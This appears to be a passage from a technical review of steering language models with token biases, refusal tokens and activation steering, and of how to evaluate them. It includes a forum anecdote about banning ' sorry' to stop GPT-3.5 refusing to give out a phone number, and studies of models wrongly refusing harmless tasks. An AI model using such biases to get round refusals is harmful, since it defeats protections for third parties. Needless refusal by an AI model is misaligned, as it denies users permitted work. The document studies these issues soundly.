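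Kou and colleagues propose a more informative test. They give a model the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error, then record how often it writes a word of doubt within the next two sentences in each case. They convert the two rates to standard normal scores and take the difference, which measures how well the doubt tracks real errors. A model that expresses doubt after 60 percent of errors and 20 percent of correct steps scores 1.09. One that does so after 90 percent of errors and 70 percent of correct steps scores only 0.76, although it expresses doubt far more often.

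Their version still detects the reaction by looking for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually", so it would miss a check if a model banned from using those words wrote "on closer look" instead. For a steered model, the better measure is whether it corrects the planted error, whatever words it uses.

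## Toxicity, refusals and the language of social groups

A badly chosen token class for self-doubt makes a reasoning model somewhat less accurate, but a badly chosen one for toxicity can stop a model from writing about gay people or in African American English, because annotators disproportionately label such text toxic. The experiments that showed this are from 2020 and 2021 and used models that are now very old, but more recent work has found related biases in the systems that judge text.

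### Filtering words and shifting the vocabulary

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from four ranges of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. GPT-2 continued each first half 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective API scored the continuations, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

Two of the tested methods changed only the token probabilities. A word filter banned the words on a public list of profanity and slurs. A "vocabulary shift" learned from labelled text how strongly each token was associated with toxic or non-toxic writing, then gave each token a fixed bias in proportion to that association. The table gives the chance that at least one continuation of a prompt was toxic. For comparison, the last two rows show further training on non-toxic text and the main method of *Plug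 and Play Language Models*, which changes the model's internal state.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 88% | 48% | 33% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% | 27% |
| Vocabulary shift | 80% | 39% | 31% |
| Further training | 59% | 23% | 9% |
| Plug and Play | 49% | 17% | 5% |

The filter and the shift had small effects, though slightly larger than this measure suggests, because a prompt counts as a failure if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation of a non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, the chance of a toxic continuation would be 2.6 percent without steering, 2.2 percent with the filter and 2.0 percent with the shift. The measure overstates the effect of Plug and Play, in the bottom row, because Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to fail. They drew fewer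 because each continuation took 14 seconds.

### Harm without a listed word

The outputs that still scored as toxic under the word filter contained none of the listed words. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar give an example in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026): a claim that most members of some group are poor because they don't value education. The claim contains no slur, and an essay on economics might need all the same words. Conversely, they point out that banning "kill" prevents a model from discussing how a drug kills cancer cells.

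One test of DExperts, which adjusts token probabilities using two auxiliary models rather than a word list, used ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Most of the statements avoid slurs and profanity. On non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, about 4.2 percent of GPT-2's unsteered continuations scored as toxic, and none of the steered ones did. On ToxiGen prompts, 1.5 percent of the steered continuations scored as toxic.

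Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts is brittle against implicit hate. Their evidence is too weak to establish that, because they don't describe running the unsteered model on ToxiGen and they allowed 30 tokens there instead of 20. The true failure rate could also be well above the reported 1.5 percent, since they scored outputs with Perspective API and toxicity classifiers often miss implicit hate. They also found that DExperts took ten times as long as GPT-2 alone. Running three models of the same size should take about three times as long, so much of the delay probably came from their implementation.

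Some harm depends on facts that are not in the text. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, imagine an unknown adult sending a 13-year-old the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", and the child's older sibling sending the same message about a surprise present. A bias calculated from the words alone would treat the two messages identically.

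### Dialects and identity terms

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) examined how steering away from toxicity affects harmless text. They trained four methods, including GeDi, on the same labelled online comments and applied them to GPT-2 Medium. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English, equivalent tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and 1,000 harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

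Plug and Play raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. With GeDi, the gap between the dialects grew as the steering got stronger. Perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on White-Aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. This means that a typical token in the African American English tweets got about 1/400 of the probability of a typical token in the White-Aligned English tweets.

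Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of those groups are common in toxic text. Suppose "gay" is ten times as common in the toxic comments as in the harmless ones. Subtracting the natural log of that ratio from the word's logit lowers it by 2.3 in every sentence, including harmless ones. Doubling the strength divides the word's odds by 100 instead of 10, so stronger steering widens the gap.

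Perplexity on existing tweets is a poor measure of how the model's own writing reads, so Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare steered and unsteered continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80 percent of raters found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's, and they judged GeDi's text more relevant only half as often for African American English prompts as for White-Aligned ones. The sample was small, and some of the loss in quality may have come from training on comments and testing on tweets.

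*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern with a 1.4-billion-parameter model at DeepMind. The researchers removed documents with high toxicity scores from the model's training data, and separately tried filtering its finished outputs and steering it with Plug and Play. All three methods rely on a toxicity classifier, as GeDi effectively does, though none of them is a logit bias.

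Filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting every kind of text tested, especially text by or about marginalised groups. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, with a loss of 3.41 for both (lower is better). After filtering, its loss was higher for female actors. Of the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering and had the largest increase in loss. Filtering also widened the existing gap in loss between African American English and White-Aligned English.

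These losses can hide a much stronger bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token rises by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. A filter that discarded nine out of ten texts about women and kept everything else would raise the loss per token on a 100-token text by at most 0.023. Anyone who looked only at the loss would probably miss this bias.

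### Scores that overstate success

On non-toxic prompts, Welbl and colleagues' strongest combinations of detoxification methods cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 44 percent to 1 percent, as measured by automatic scores. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. But when they examined texts from the strongly detoxified models that still had a Perspective toxicity score above 0.75, they judged most of them harmless. Of the texts from the model with the most heavily filtered training data that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay".

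This is partly because false alarms make up a larger share of flags as toxic text becomes rarer. Suppose a scorer flags 90 percent of toxic texts and 1 percent of harmless ones. If 5 percent of a model's texts are toxic, about one flag in six is a false alarm. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.1 percent, false alarms make up 92 percent of the flags. Further work to lower the score would then mostly remove harmless text. The standard test can also cause false alarms because it cuts texts off after 20 tokens, which can leave a fragment such as "ass" at the end.

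Perspective API may also have exaggerated differences between dialects. Welbl and colleagues had the model continue tweets in each dialect, before and after the heaviest filtering of its training data. In the table, Perspective API's figures are the chance of at least one toxic continuation, and the human figures are average ratings from 0 to 1.

| Model and judge | African American English prompts | White-Aligned English prompts |
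|---|---|---|
| Original, Perspective API | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Filtered, Perspective API | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Original, human raters | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered, human raters | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The raters found about the same toxicity in both dialects, but with only 100 texts per cell, they could easily have missed a difference proportional to the one in the scorer's results.

### Newer evidence and possible remedies

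Current systems for scoring text still have some of these faults. *Rejected Dialects*, a 2025 paper, reports biases against African American Language in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two recent language models built for moderation. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system distinguished harmful from harmless uses of language less well than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. An adjustment to token probabilities calculated from these systems' scores would carry over their errors, although the systems do not steer outputs themselves.

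One remedy is to improve the labels. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its probable dialect. Another remedy is to edit the token table by hand. A person can find "gay" and "Muslim" in a fixed table and set their biases to zero, which is impossible with GeDi because its bias is spread across an auxiliary model's weights. But the person must still find other group terms, and editing works less well for a dialect, which consists of many small differences in grammar and spelling, such as "sum" for "some". According to the 2025 paper *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, reducing one bias can also make others worse.

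### Fitting the steering to each user

People disagree about what counts as toxic, so a single bias for everyone will be too strong for some users and too weak for others. Trache (2026), in *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tried to fit the steering to each user's sensitivities. The data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated the answers of language models. Perspective API scored each answer for six attributes, including insult, threat and profanity. A user's sensitivity to an attribute c is

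s(c) = Σ d p(c) / Σ d

Here p(c) is an answer's score for the attribute, and d is how much the user disliked the answer, from 0 (a rating of 100) to 1 (a rating of 0). Trache ranked users on each attribute and assigned each user to the attribute on which they ranked highest.

The steering works like DExperts, but uses Llama 3.1 8B for all three models. One copy is told to be respectful and another to be hostile in the way the user dislikes, and α again sets the strength. The test measured how far, on average, each answer's six scores were from those of the answer the user had accepted in PRISM.

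At the strongest setting, α = 2.2, steering reduced this distance by 12.65 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 70.60 to 70.22 percent. Without the respectful copy, the reduction was only 9.58 percent, and accuracy fell to 68.48 percent. But at α = 0.25, steering increased the distance by 8.65 percent. Trache suggests that the signal was too weak to overcome the model's tendencies, but a weak signal should leave the distance almost unchanged. The perplexity of the answers also dropped from 3.23 without steering to about 2.72 at low strength, then rose to 2.96. The steered and unsteered runs may therefore have differed in something other than steering strength.

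The thesis includes no test in which every user gets the same steering, so the gain may have nothing to do with personalisation. The profiles are also crude. Someone who gives low ratings to wrong answers still gets a toxicity category, because the formula does not account for why the user disliked an answer. For users aged 45 to 64, the distance fell by more than a quarter, while for those aged 18 to 24 it grew by 4 percent. Trache warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the age groups differed greatly in size. The thesis also lacks human ratings of the steered answers, so it cannot show whether users would prefer them.

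### Banning "sorry"

In March 2023, a user called AI.Dev started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, because a banned word kept appearing. The ban covered only the form of the word without a leading space. Another participant realised that the same mistake explained a failed attempt to stop GPT-3.5 from refusing requests. When the participant asked for somebody's phone number, the model refused with "I'm sorry". With the correct form, " sorry", banned, it still refused, using "I'm afraid I cannot" instead.

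The model still refused after " sorry" was banned, much as the reasoning models replaced "wait" with "hold on". The probability of " sorry" at that step depends on both how likely the model is to refuse and how likely it is to phrase a refusal that way, and the ban changes only the phrasing. Banning " afraid" as well would presumably have led to a third wording.

A longer list of phrases would catch more refusals but still miss many. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI" to detect refusals in 160 texts and checked the results against an independent judge. The list flagged 47 texts, 46 of them correctly, but missed 34 of the 80 refusals. Many of those it missed declined indirectly, for instance by objecting that the request would perpetuate a harmful stereotype. Some of the texts came from a model under activation steering so strong that its output had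 degenerated, so the list may do better on ordinary text.

Phrase lists also depend on the model and the language. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) adjusts the probabilities of a hand-made set of English refusal tokens according to context. Other models and languages may begin refusals differently, so the paper proposes collecting common openings automatically from a sample of each model's refusals.

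### A token trained to stand for refusal

A 2024 method adds a special refusal token to the model's vocabulary and places it before every refusal in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the model to generate the token before refusing, and to refuse whenever the token is present. Whether the model refuses is therefore determined at a single step, before it generates any wording, and software can read the probability of refusal at that step.

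The software compares the refusal token's probability with a threshold. If the probability is above the threshold, the software lets the model begin with that token, and a refusal follows. Otherwise, it blocks the token and the model answers the request. If each kind of refusal has its own token, each can have its own threshold. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh et al., 2026) uses a version of Llama 3 8B that has different tokens for categories such as violence, illegal activity and self-harm. With these tokens, a company running a crime-fiction website could allow more violence without loosening the rules on self-harm.

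A threshold t has nearly the same effect as a logit bias of

b = ln[(1 − t) / t]

because this bias raises a token with probability t to exactly 0.5. The table illustrates the trade-off with invented figures for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

| Threshold | Equivalent bias | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.1 | +2.2 | 10 | 80 |
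| 0.01 | +4.6 | 1 | 300 |

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. If the two are equally bad, 0.5 is the best of the three, with 50 errors in total. If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the weighted totals are 290, 170 and 309, so 0.1 is best. Refusing is better than answering when p × c exceeds (1 − p) × r, where p is the probability that the request is harmful, and c and r measure how bad it is to wrongly answer and to wrongly refuse. The ideal threshold is therefore r / (r + c). This assumes that the token's probability matches the true chance of harm. It rarely does exactly, so in practice one has to count both kinds of error on test requests.

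Wrongful refusals are still common. *SafeConstellations* (2026) found that models refuse harmless tasks, such as translation, when the input text contains something harmful. If the training data includes such refusals, the model will learn to predict the refusal token for them too, and no threshold on the token's probability can separate them from justified refusals.

Lowering both errors at once requires better information about the request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered activations along eleven directions associated with refusal. The directions produced different kinds of refusal, ranging from ethical objections to complaints that the request was unclear, but all gave nearly the same trade-off between justified and wrongful refusals. Alagharu and colleagues reduced both errors by adding a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to determine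 whether to steer toward or away from refusal. They extracted the steering directions from the model trained with refusal tokens, so that training had organised its internal state in a useful way even though the final method no longer adjusts the tokens' logits.

### Marking harm in the middle of an answer

A refusal token at the start of an answer can only reflect the request. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to produce a warning token wherever the text is harmful or about to become so. The training data included harmful answers with the token inserted at random positions, mostly near the beginning.

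The loss function has three terms. The first trains the model to predict the warning token in harmful text. The other two limit changes to the model's other behaviour by keeping its text close to what the original model would have written, both after the token and in harmless conversations. The provider's software checks for the token and can withhold the answer, and users never see the token.

Xhonneux and colleagues describe adding a logit bias to make the token more or less likely, but they monitored its probability instead. Their thresholds were 0.001 for two of the models and 0.01 for the third, equivalent to biases of +6.9 and +4.6. Such low thresholds can catch harm even when the token's probability is small, but checking at every step creates many chances for a false alarm. If the probability crossed the threshold at one in 1,000 steps in harmless answers, and the steps were independent,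 18 percent of harmless 200-token answers would trigger a warning.

### What a trained token costs

The main difficulty in choosing a token class is that a concept such as refusal has no complete list of words. Training a single token to stand for refusal avoids this problem, and a bias on that token acts directly on the decision to refuse. The same approach should work for other concepts that lack distinctive words, if there are enough labeled examples.

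The labels raise the same problem that Xu and colleagues found in toxicity data. If the training examples contain more refusals of requests in one dialect, the token's probability will probably be higher for that dialect, and a model that uses a single threshold will then refuse its speakers more often. Anyone who controls such a token can also steer a model toward harmful output, so *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) hides from users the tokens that switch its model between safety modes.

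Logit bias is attractive because it needs no training, whereas a refusal token requires data, fine-tuning and access to the weights, and works only in models trained to use it. Users of a hosted model would depend on the provider to train the token and to let them adjust its threshold.

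## Testing the result and choosing among methods

A single request was enough to show that banning the token " sorry" did not stop GPT-3.5 from refusing. Most steering failures are harder to detect. A steered model can use the right words but get its facts wrong, or do better on a test for reasons unrelated to the chosen tokens.

Suppose a company's support assistant apologises too often, and the company puts a bias of −3 on "sorry", "apologies" and "apologise" in all their forms. To test the result, the company needs prompts that it did not use to choose the words or the strength of the bias. It should run each prompt with and without the bias, at the same temperature and token limit.

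### A test in six steps

The company first counts the class's tokens in the replies. This catches technical faults, such as an interface that ignores the bias, a word form missing from the list, or token IDs from another tokenizer. If the apology words are as common as before, the remaining steps can wait until someone finds the fault.

People or a judge model then rate whether each reply apologises, without knowing which replies had the bias. This catches substitutions such as "we let you down". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives example instructions for a judge model to rate how strongly a text expresses a concept, from 0 to 2. The text need not contain the concept's name. The judge rates the quality of the writing in a separate request. Both requests include an instruction to score only the continuation, since a prompt that mentions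 the concept could otherwise raise the score.

Judges make mistakes, so the company should compare the judge's verdicts with people's on a few hundred replies. If the judge catches a share s of the replies that apologise and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the true share of apologetic replies is

(measured share − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a measured rate of 39 percent corresponds to a true rate of 40 percent, and a measured rate of 22 percent to a true rate of 20 percent. The company should estimate s and f separately for steered replies, because a judge may recognise "sorry" more easily than the wording that replaces it.

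The third step is to score tasks unrelated to apologies, such as arithmetic or questions about delivery dates. A drop in accuracy shows that the bias has damaged more than the tone. It helps to count unfinished answers separately, because when the token limit is tight, a bias that shortens answers can raise accuracy by letting more of them finish, which can look like better reasoning.

Perplexity roughly measures fluency, but only if the unsteered model computes it. A bias of +5 raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.60. The token's surprise, the negative log of its probability, is therefore only 0.5 under the steered model but still 4.6 under the unsteered one. If a steered model repeated one word for a whole page, it would give that page a low perplexity, as if the text were fluent. Even the unsteered model assigns high probability to repetition once it has started, so evaluators should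 also count repeated phrases and read some of the replies.

The fifth step is to look for changes in other concepts. Fewer apologies may come with less warmth, more refusals or more blame for the customer. The company should choose these concepts before it sees the results. If it tests twenty of them at the usual 5 percent threshold, on average one will appear to change by chance.

Finally, the company repeats the test with a class of random tokens and at several strengths. The random class should be about as large and as common as the real one and get the same bias. If it reduces apologies nearly as much, the choice of words mattered little. The shuffled tables for SWAI and the control words in Yu and colleagues' experiment served this purpose. Testing several strengths shows whether the effect changes steadily with the bias or appears at only one setting.

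The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| | No bias | −3 on apology words | Ban on apology words | −3 on random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology words per 1,000 tokens | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Replies that apologise, according to the judge | 39% | 22% | 18% | 38% |
| Delivery questions answered correctly | 81% | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| Perplexity under the unsteered model | 8.0 | 8.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
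| Replies that readers find cold | 10% | 13% | 26% | 10% |

A bias of −3 removes 85 percent of the apologies by word count, but only half by the corrected ratings. The ban removes only a few more and makes the replies colder and less accurate. The bias on random words leaves apologies almost unchanged, so the reduction comes from the chosen words.

### What fifty test items can show

A difference of a few points means little in a small test. If a model answers 30 of 50 questions correctly, its accuracy is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of

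0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

Suppose a model gets 30 of 50 questions right without a bias. Its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent. If it gets 35 of 50 right with a bias, and the two runs used different questions, the interval for the 10-point gain runs from −9 to +29 points.

Using the same questions in both runs helps, because hard questions then affect both scores equally. If 7 answers changed from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong, the interval would narrow to between −1 and +21 points, which still includes zero. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 2 would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. Measuring the gain to within 5 points would take about 260 shared questions, or about 690 for each run if the questions differed.

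Detecting rare failures also takes a large test. If a banned idea never appears in 50 replies, its true rate could still be almost 6 percent, since at that rate 50 clean replies in a row would occur about one time in twenty. Repeated samples for the same concept add less information than independent ones. A test with 20 replies for each of 100 concepts has 2,000 replies, but if the scores within a concept have a correlation of 0.3, those replies are only as informative as about 300 independent ones.

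Trying many settings makes a small test even less reliable. If 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 60 percent, and each is tested on its own 50 questions, the best will score about 73 percent on average. The final test therefore needs prompts that were not used to choose the setting.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, used 50 word pairs per task to test function vectors, which are meant to replace worked examples in the prompt. They considered 50 enough because they were interested only in large changes. They reported the best result across eight vector sizes, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers. Reporting the best result favoured the method, which makes their negative finding more convincing. Even with the best settings, function vectors reached 90 percent of the accuracy achieved with five examples in only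 52 percent of the combinations of model and task.

### Two scoring traps

The same paper uncovered a scoring error in the evaluation of DoLa, a 2024 method for making answers more factual. DoLa reads token probabilities from an early layer of the model as well as from the last one, and favours tokens whose probability rises most between the two. Each token's score is

F(v) = log q_last(v) − log q_early(v)

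These scores are logits, which have to go through softmax to become log-probabilities. The original evaluation skipped that step and added up the logits of the tokens in each answer to TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. Da Silva and colleagues found that the scores were all positive, so every additional token raised an answer's total.

Suppose a false answer has three tokens with a log-probability of −1.0 each, and a true answer has eight tokens with −1.2 each. The totals are −3.0 and −9.6, so the false answer scores higher. Applying softmax after adding 20 to every token's score would cancel the 20. Without softmax, the totals become 57.0 and 150.4, and the true answer scores higher because it has more tokens.

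To demonstrate the effect, Da Silva and colleagues shifted the logits of ten unsteered models so that all were positive, added 20 and skipped softmax. The table gives the results for five of the models. "Top answer" is the percentage of questions where the highest-scoring answer was true, and "true share" is the percentage of the total score that went to true answers.

| Model | Top answer, normal scoring | Top answer, 20 added | True share, normal scoring | True share, 20 added |
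|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 25.1 | 34.4 | 39.6 | 51.9 |
| Llama 7B | 25.7 | 31.8 | 40.6 | 61.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 | 36.2 | 48.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.8 | 35.1 | 58.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44.2 | 40.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 |

Although the models themselves had not changed, the true share rose for all ten. The top-answer score rose for the seven smaller models and fell for the three with 70 billion parameters or more.

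With correct scoring, DoLa raised Llama 7B's true share from 41 to 52 percent, instead of the 64 percent in the original evaluation. Of the nine other models, only Pythia showed a clear gain, and Qwen 2 72B got worse. Anyone can check for this error by adding a constant to every logit and rescoring the answers. If the result changes, the scoring is wrong. Correct log-probabilities have a milder length bias in the opposite direction, because each additional token lowers the total, so comparing true and false answers of similar length is also useful.

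Averaging concept and quality scores across texts before combining them can make a method look better than it is. Madsen and colleagues combine a concept score c and a quality score q in a harmonic mean, 2 / (1/c + 1/q), which is low if either score is low. Suppose half the texts score 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half score 0 for concept and 2 for quality. Both averages are 1, so their harmonic mean is also 1, even though no text is usable. Computing the harmonic mean for each text before averaging gives 0. For one version of their model, Madsen and colleagues report 1.148 when they average first and 0.963 when they score each text separately.

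### Activation steering as a fixed bias

In the last layer, activation steering is nearly the same as a fixed bias. The logits are Wh, where h is the model's final internal state and the output matrix W has one row for each token. Adding a vector v with strength α gives

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The term αWv is a fixed bias because it contains one number per token and does not depend on the prefix. For example, let v be (1, 0), and let the rows of W for "thanks" and "idiot" be (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A strength of α = 1.5 then adds 3 to the logit of "thanks" and subtracts 1.5 from that of "idiot".

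But most fixed biases do not correspond to any vector v. Llama 3 8B has an internal state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so v cannot set every token's bias independently. A vector that promotes "thanks" will also change the logits of many unrelated tokens.

Most models also rescale the internal state to a standard length before multiplying it by W, but the equation leaves out this step. If αv is as long as h and at a right angle to it, their sum is 1.41 times as long as h. Rescaling then shrinks the original logits to 71 percent of their size, which flattens the probabilities just as a temperature of 1.41 would. If αv is at the same angle but ten times as long as h, the original logits shrink to 10 percent.

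*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as steering strength grows, the logits approach those of the rescaled steering vector alone, so in the limit the prompt has no influence. A request for a poem and a question about tax would then get the same next-token probabilities. The result also holds for steering in earlier layers, because later layers can add only a limited amount to the internal state. Adding the same very large bias to the logits of a whole class of tokens does not erase the prompt's influence, because the tokens in the class keep their original relative probabilities.

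At ordinary strengths, steering an earlier layer has an advantage over a fixed bias because its effect on the logits can vary with the prefix. This is possible because the later layers process the changed state together with the rest of the context.

### Finding a strength that is not too high

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied smaller strengths, using a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. As the strength increases, most tokens of the target concept first become more likely and then less likely, while a few continue to rise. The same thing happens with any token class whose members have different weights. Suppose each unit of strength adds 1 to the logit of "joyful" and 0.8 to that of "happy":

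| Strength | "happy" | "joyful" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.949 |
| 5 | 0.713 | 0.039 | 0.248 |
| 10 | 0.866 | 0.128 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.478 | 0.522 | 0.000 |
| 30 | 0.110 | 0.890 | 0.000 |

The small difference in weight has little effect at a strength of 5, but at 30 it makes "joyful" dominate. The text becomes repetitive at strengths well below 30, because almost no probability is left for other words.

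Experiments on eleven language models showed the same rise and fall. At a steering strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "geometric" for mathematics, but for lying they included "thieves" and "truth". People can therefore use a steering vector to find candidates for a token class, but they still have to check them.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how often the concept appeared by generating 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and having a judge model label them. The share that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. In some cases it dropped at higher strengths because punctuation had become the most likely token and the text had degenerated.

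They also derived the cost of steering. At small strengths, the average loss on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength. For a token class with probability P and a small bias b, the formula reduces to

increase in loss ≈ ½ b² P(1 − P)

Doubling a small bias roughly doubles its effect on the class's probability but quadruples the increase in loss. This estimate assumes that the unsteered model predicts the text perfectly, so any change makes it worse. In tests on a million tokens of web text, the loss did rise whether the bias was positive or negative. It levelled off at very high strengths, where the output hardly depended on the prompt.

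Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first ruling out strengths at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt, then choosing the remaining strength that expresses the concept most strongly with an acceptable loss of quality. A simple check is to compare the next-token probabilities after two unrelated prompts. If they are almost identical, the steering is far too strong.

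### Steerling-8B, a model built from concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model that computes its logits from concepts. It has 8 billion parameters and fills in text in blocks of 64 tokens, in no fixed order within a block. Its final internal state is the sum of 33,732 named concepts, about 101,000 unnamed ones that it learned by itself, and a remainder. The contribution of concept i to the logit of token y is

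k_i × (K_i · W_y)

Here k_i is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how active the concept is in the current context. K_i is the concept's vector and W_y is the token's row of the output matrix, so their product is a fixed number for each pair of concept and token. Each concept therefore has a fixed bias for every token, and the context determines how strongly the model applies those biases. Madsen and colleagues, who built the model at Guide Labs, found that concepts account for about 88 percent of the size of the logits. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share a user can steer by name is smaller.

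To amplify a concept, the software adds its vector to the internal state in several layers. At first, about a third of the concepts, especially rarer ones, never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues trained the model to respond by injecting concepts during four short phases and rewarding it for using words typical of them. In a comparison of two otherwise identical training runs, this raised the quality of steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 out of 2 and the concept score from 1.21 to 1.24. Accuracy on general benchmarks barely changed.

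Suppression combines a push in the opposite direction inside the model with a fixed logit bias. The software replaces negative entries in the concept's table with zero before subtracting it, because subtracting a negative entry would promote that token. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, the tokens with negative entries included "problem" and "breakpoints". If "journal" has an entry of 2 and "breakpoints" has −1.5, subtracting twice the original table would lower the logit of "journal" by 4 but raise that of "breakpoints" by 3, which multiplies its odds by 20.

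Guide Labs has published two tests of amplification, one of them in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026). In both, a judge model rated the texts from 0 to 2.

| Test | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, 100 concepts | No steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| | Amplification | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| Madsen and colleagues, 72 concepts, before steering training | No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
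| | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| | Amplification | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Madsen and colleagues, after steering training | Amplification | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Amplification clearly works, but it lowered the quality score by 16 percent in Nguyen's test and by 12 percent in the other test before steering training. The two tests used different set-ups, so their scores cannot be compared.

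The evidence for suppression is weaker. In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 80 to 29 percent. But the company combined suppression with a second technique, which copies the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto other prompts, so the result doesn't show how much suppression contributed. A model that refused every request would score zero on this test, the best possible result, and Guide Labs doesn't report how many harmless requests the model refused or how good its answers were.

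In a later demonstration, Guide Labs used suppression to remove gender bias. Asked to describe a computer scientist, the model described a man, and suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral. Guide Labs concludes that users can be more confident in the chatbot's support for hiring. But a single description is not evidence about hiring decisions, and suppressing such a broad concept could affect any text about people and their jobs. The fifth step of the test would check for this kind of side effect.

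Users also have to accept a weaker model. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.0 for Llama 3 8B and 48.2 for Llama 2 7B. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 55.4 for Llama 3 8B. Much of the gap may come from less training rather than from the concepts, because the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

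### Against prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting had the best overall score in Madsen and colleagues' comparison, although they had designed the model for steering. Amplification expressed the concept more strongly, but prompting produced much better text. Steering training later raised amplification's score to 1.148, close to prompting's 1.156. That comparison favors amplification, because prompting was scored on the model before this additional training, which may have improved prompting too.

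Earlier results also favoured prompting. Ashok and Poczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, found that prompting beat specialised control methods on most tasks when the model had been trained to follow instructions. Da Silva and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, in which prompting also beat steering with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into separate features. SWAI's large lead over prompting came from base models, so it does not contradict these results.

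Guide Labs acknowledges that changing the prompt can often replace amplification, but considers prompts less reliable for suppression. This is plausible, since an instruction to avoid a word has to mention it, while a ban works whatever the prompt contains. However, this advantage is limited because the model can substitute other words for the banned one.

A fair comparison of token biases and instructions requires putting the same effort into each. Someone who tries twenty bias strengths should also try twenty versions of the instruction, and should test the two methods together. For example, an instruction to be brief and factual could prevent most apologies, and a mild bias against "sorry" could then prevent some of the rest.

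Fine-tuning can change behaviors that no list of tokens captures. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, it shortened answers far more than a fixed bias did. For harmful answers, by contrast, Guide Labs reports that concept control did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrected examples. But the company fine-tuned a Llama model and applied concept control to Steerling-8B, so the difference could come from the models. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B as well would remove this problem.

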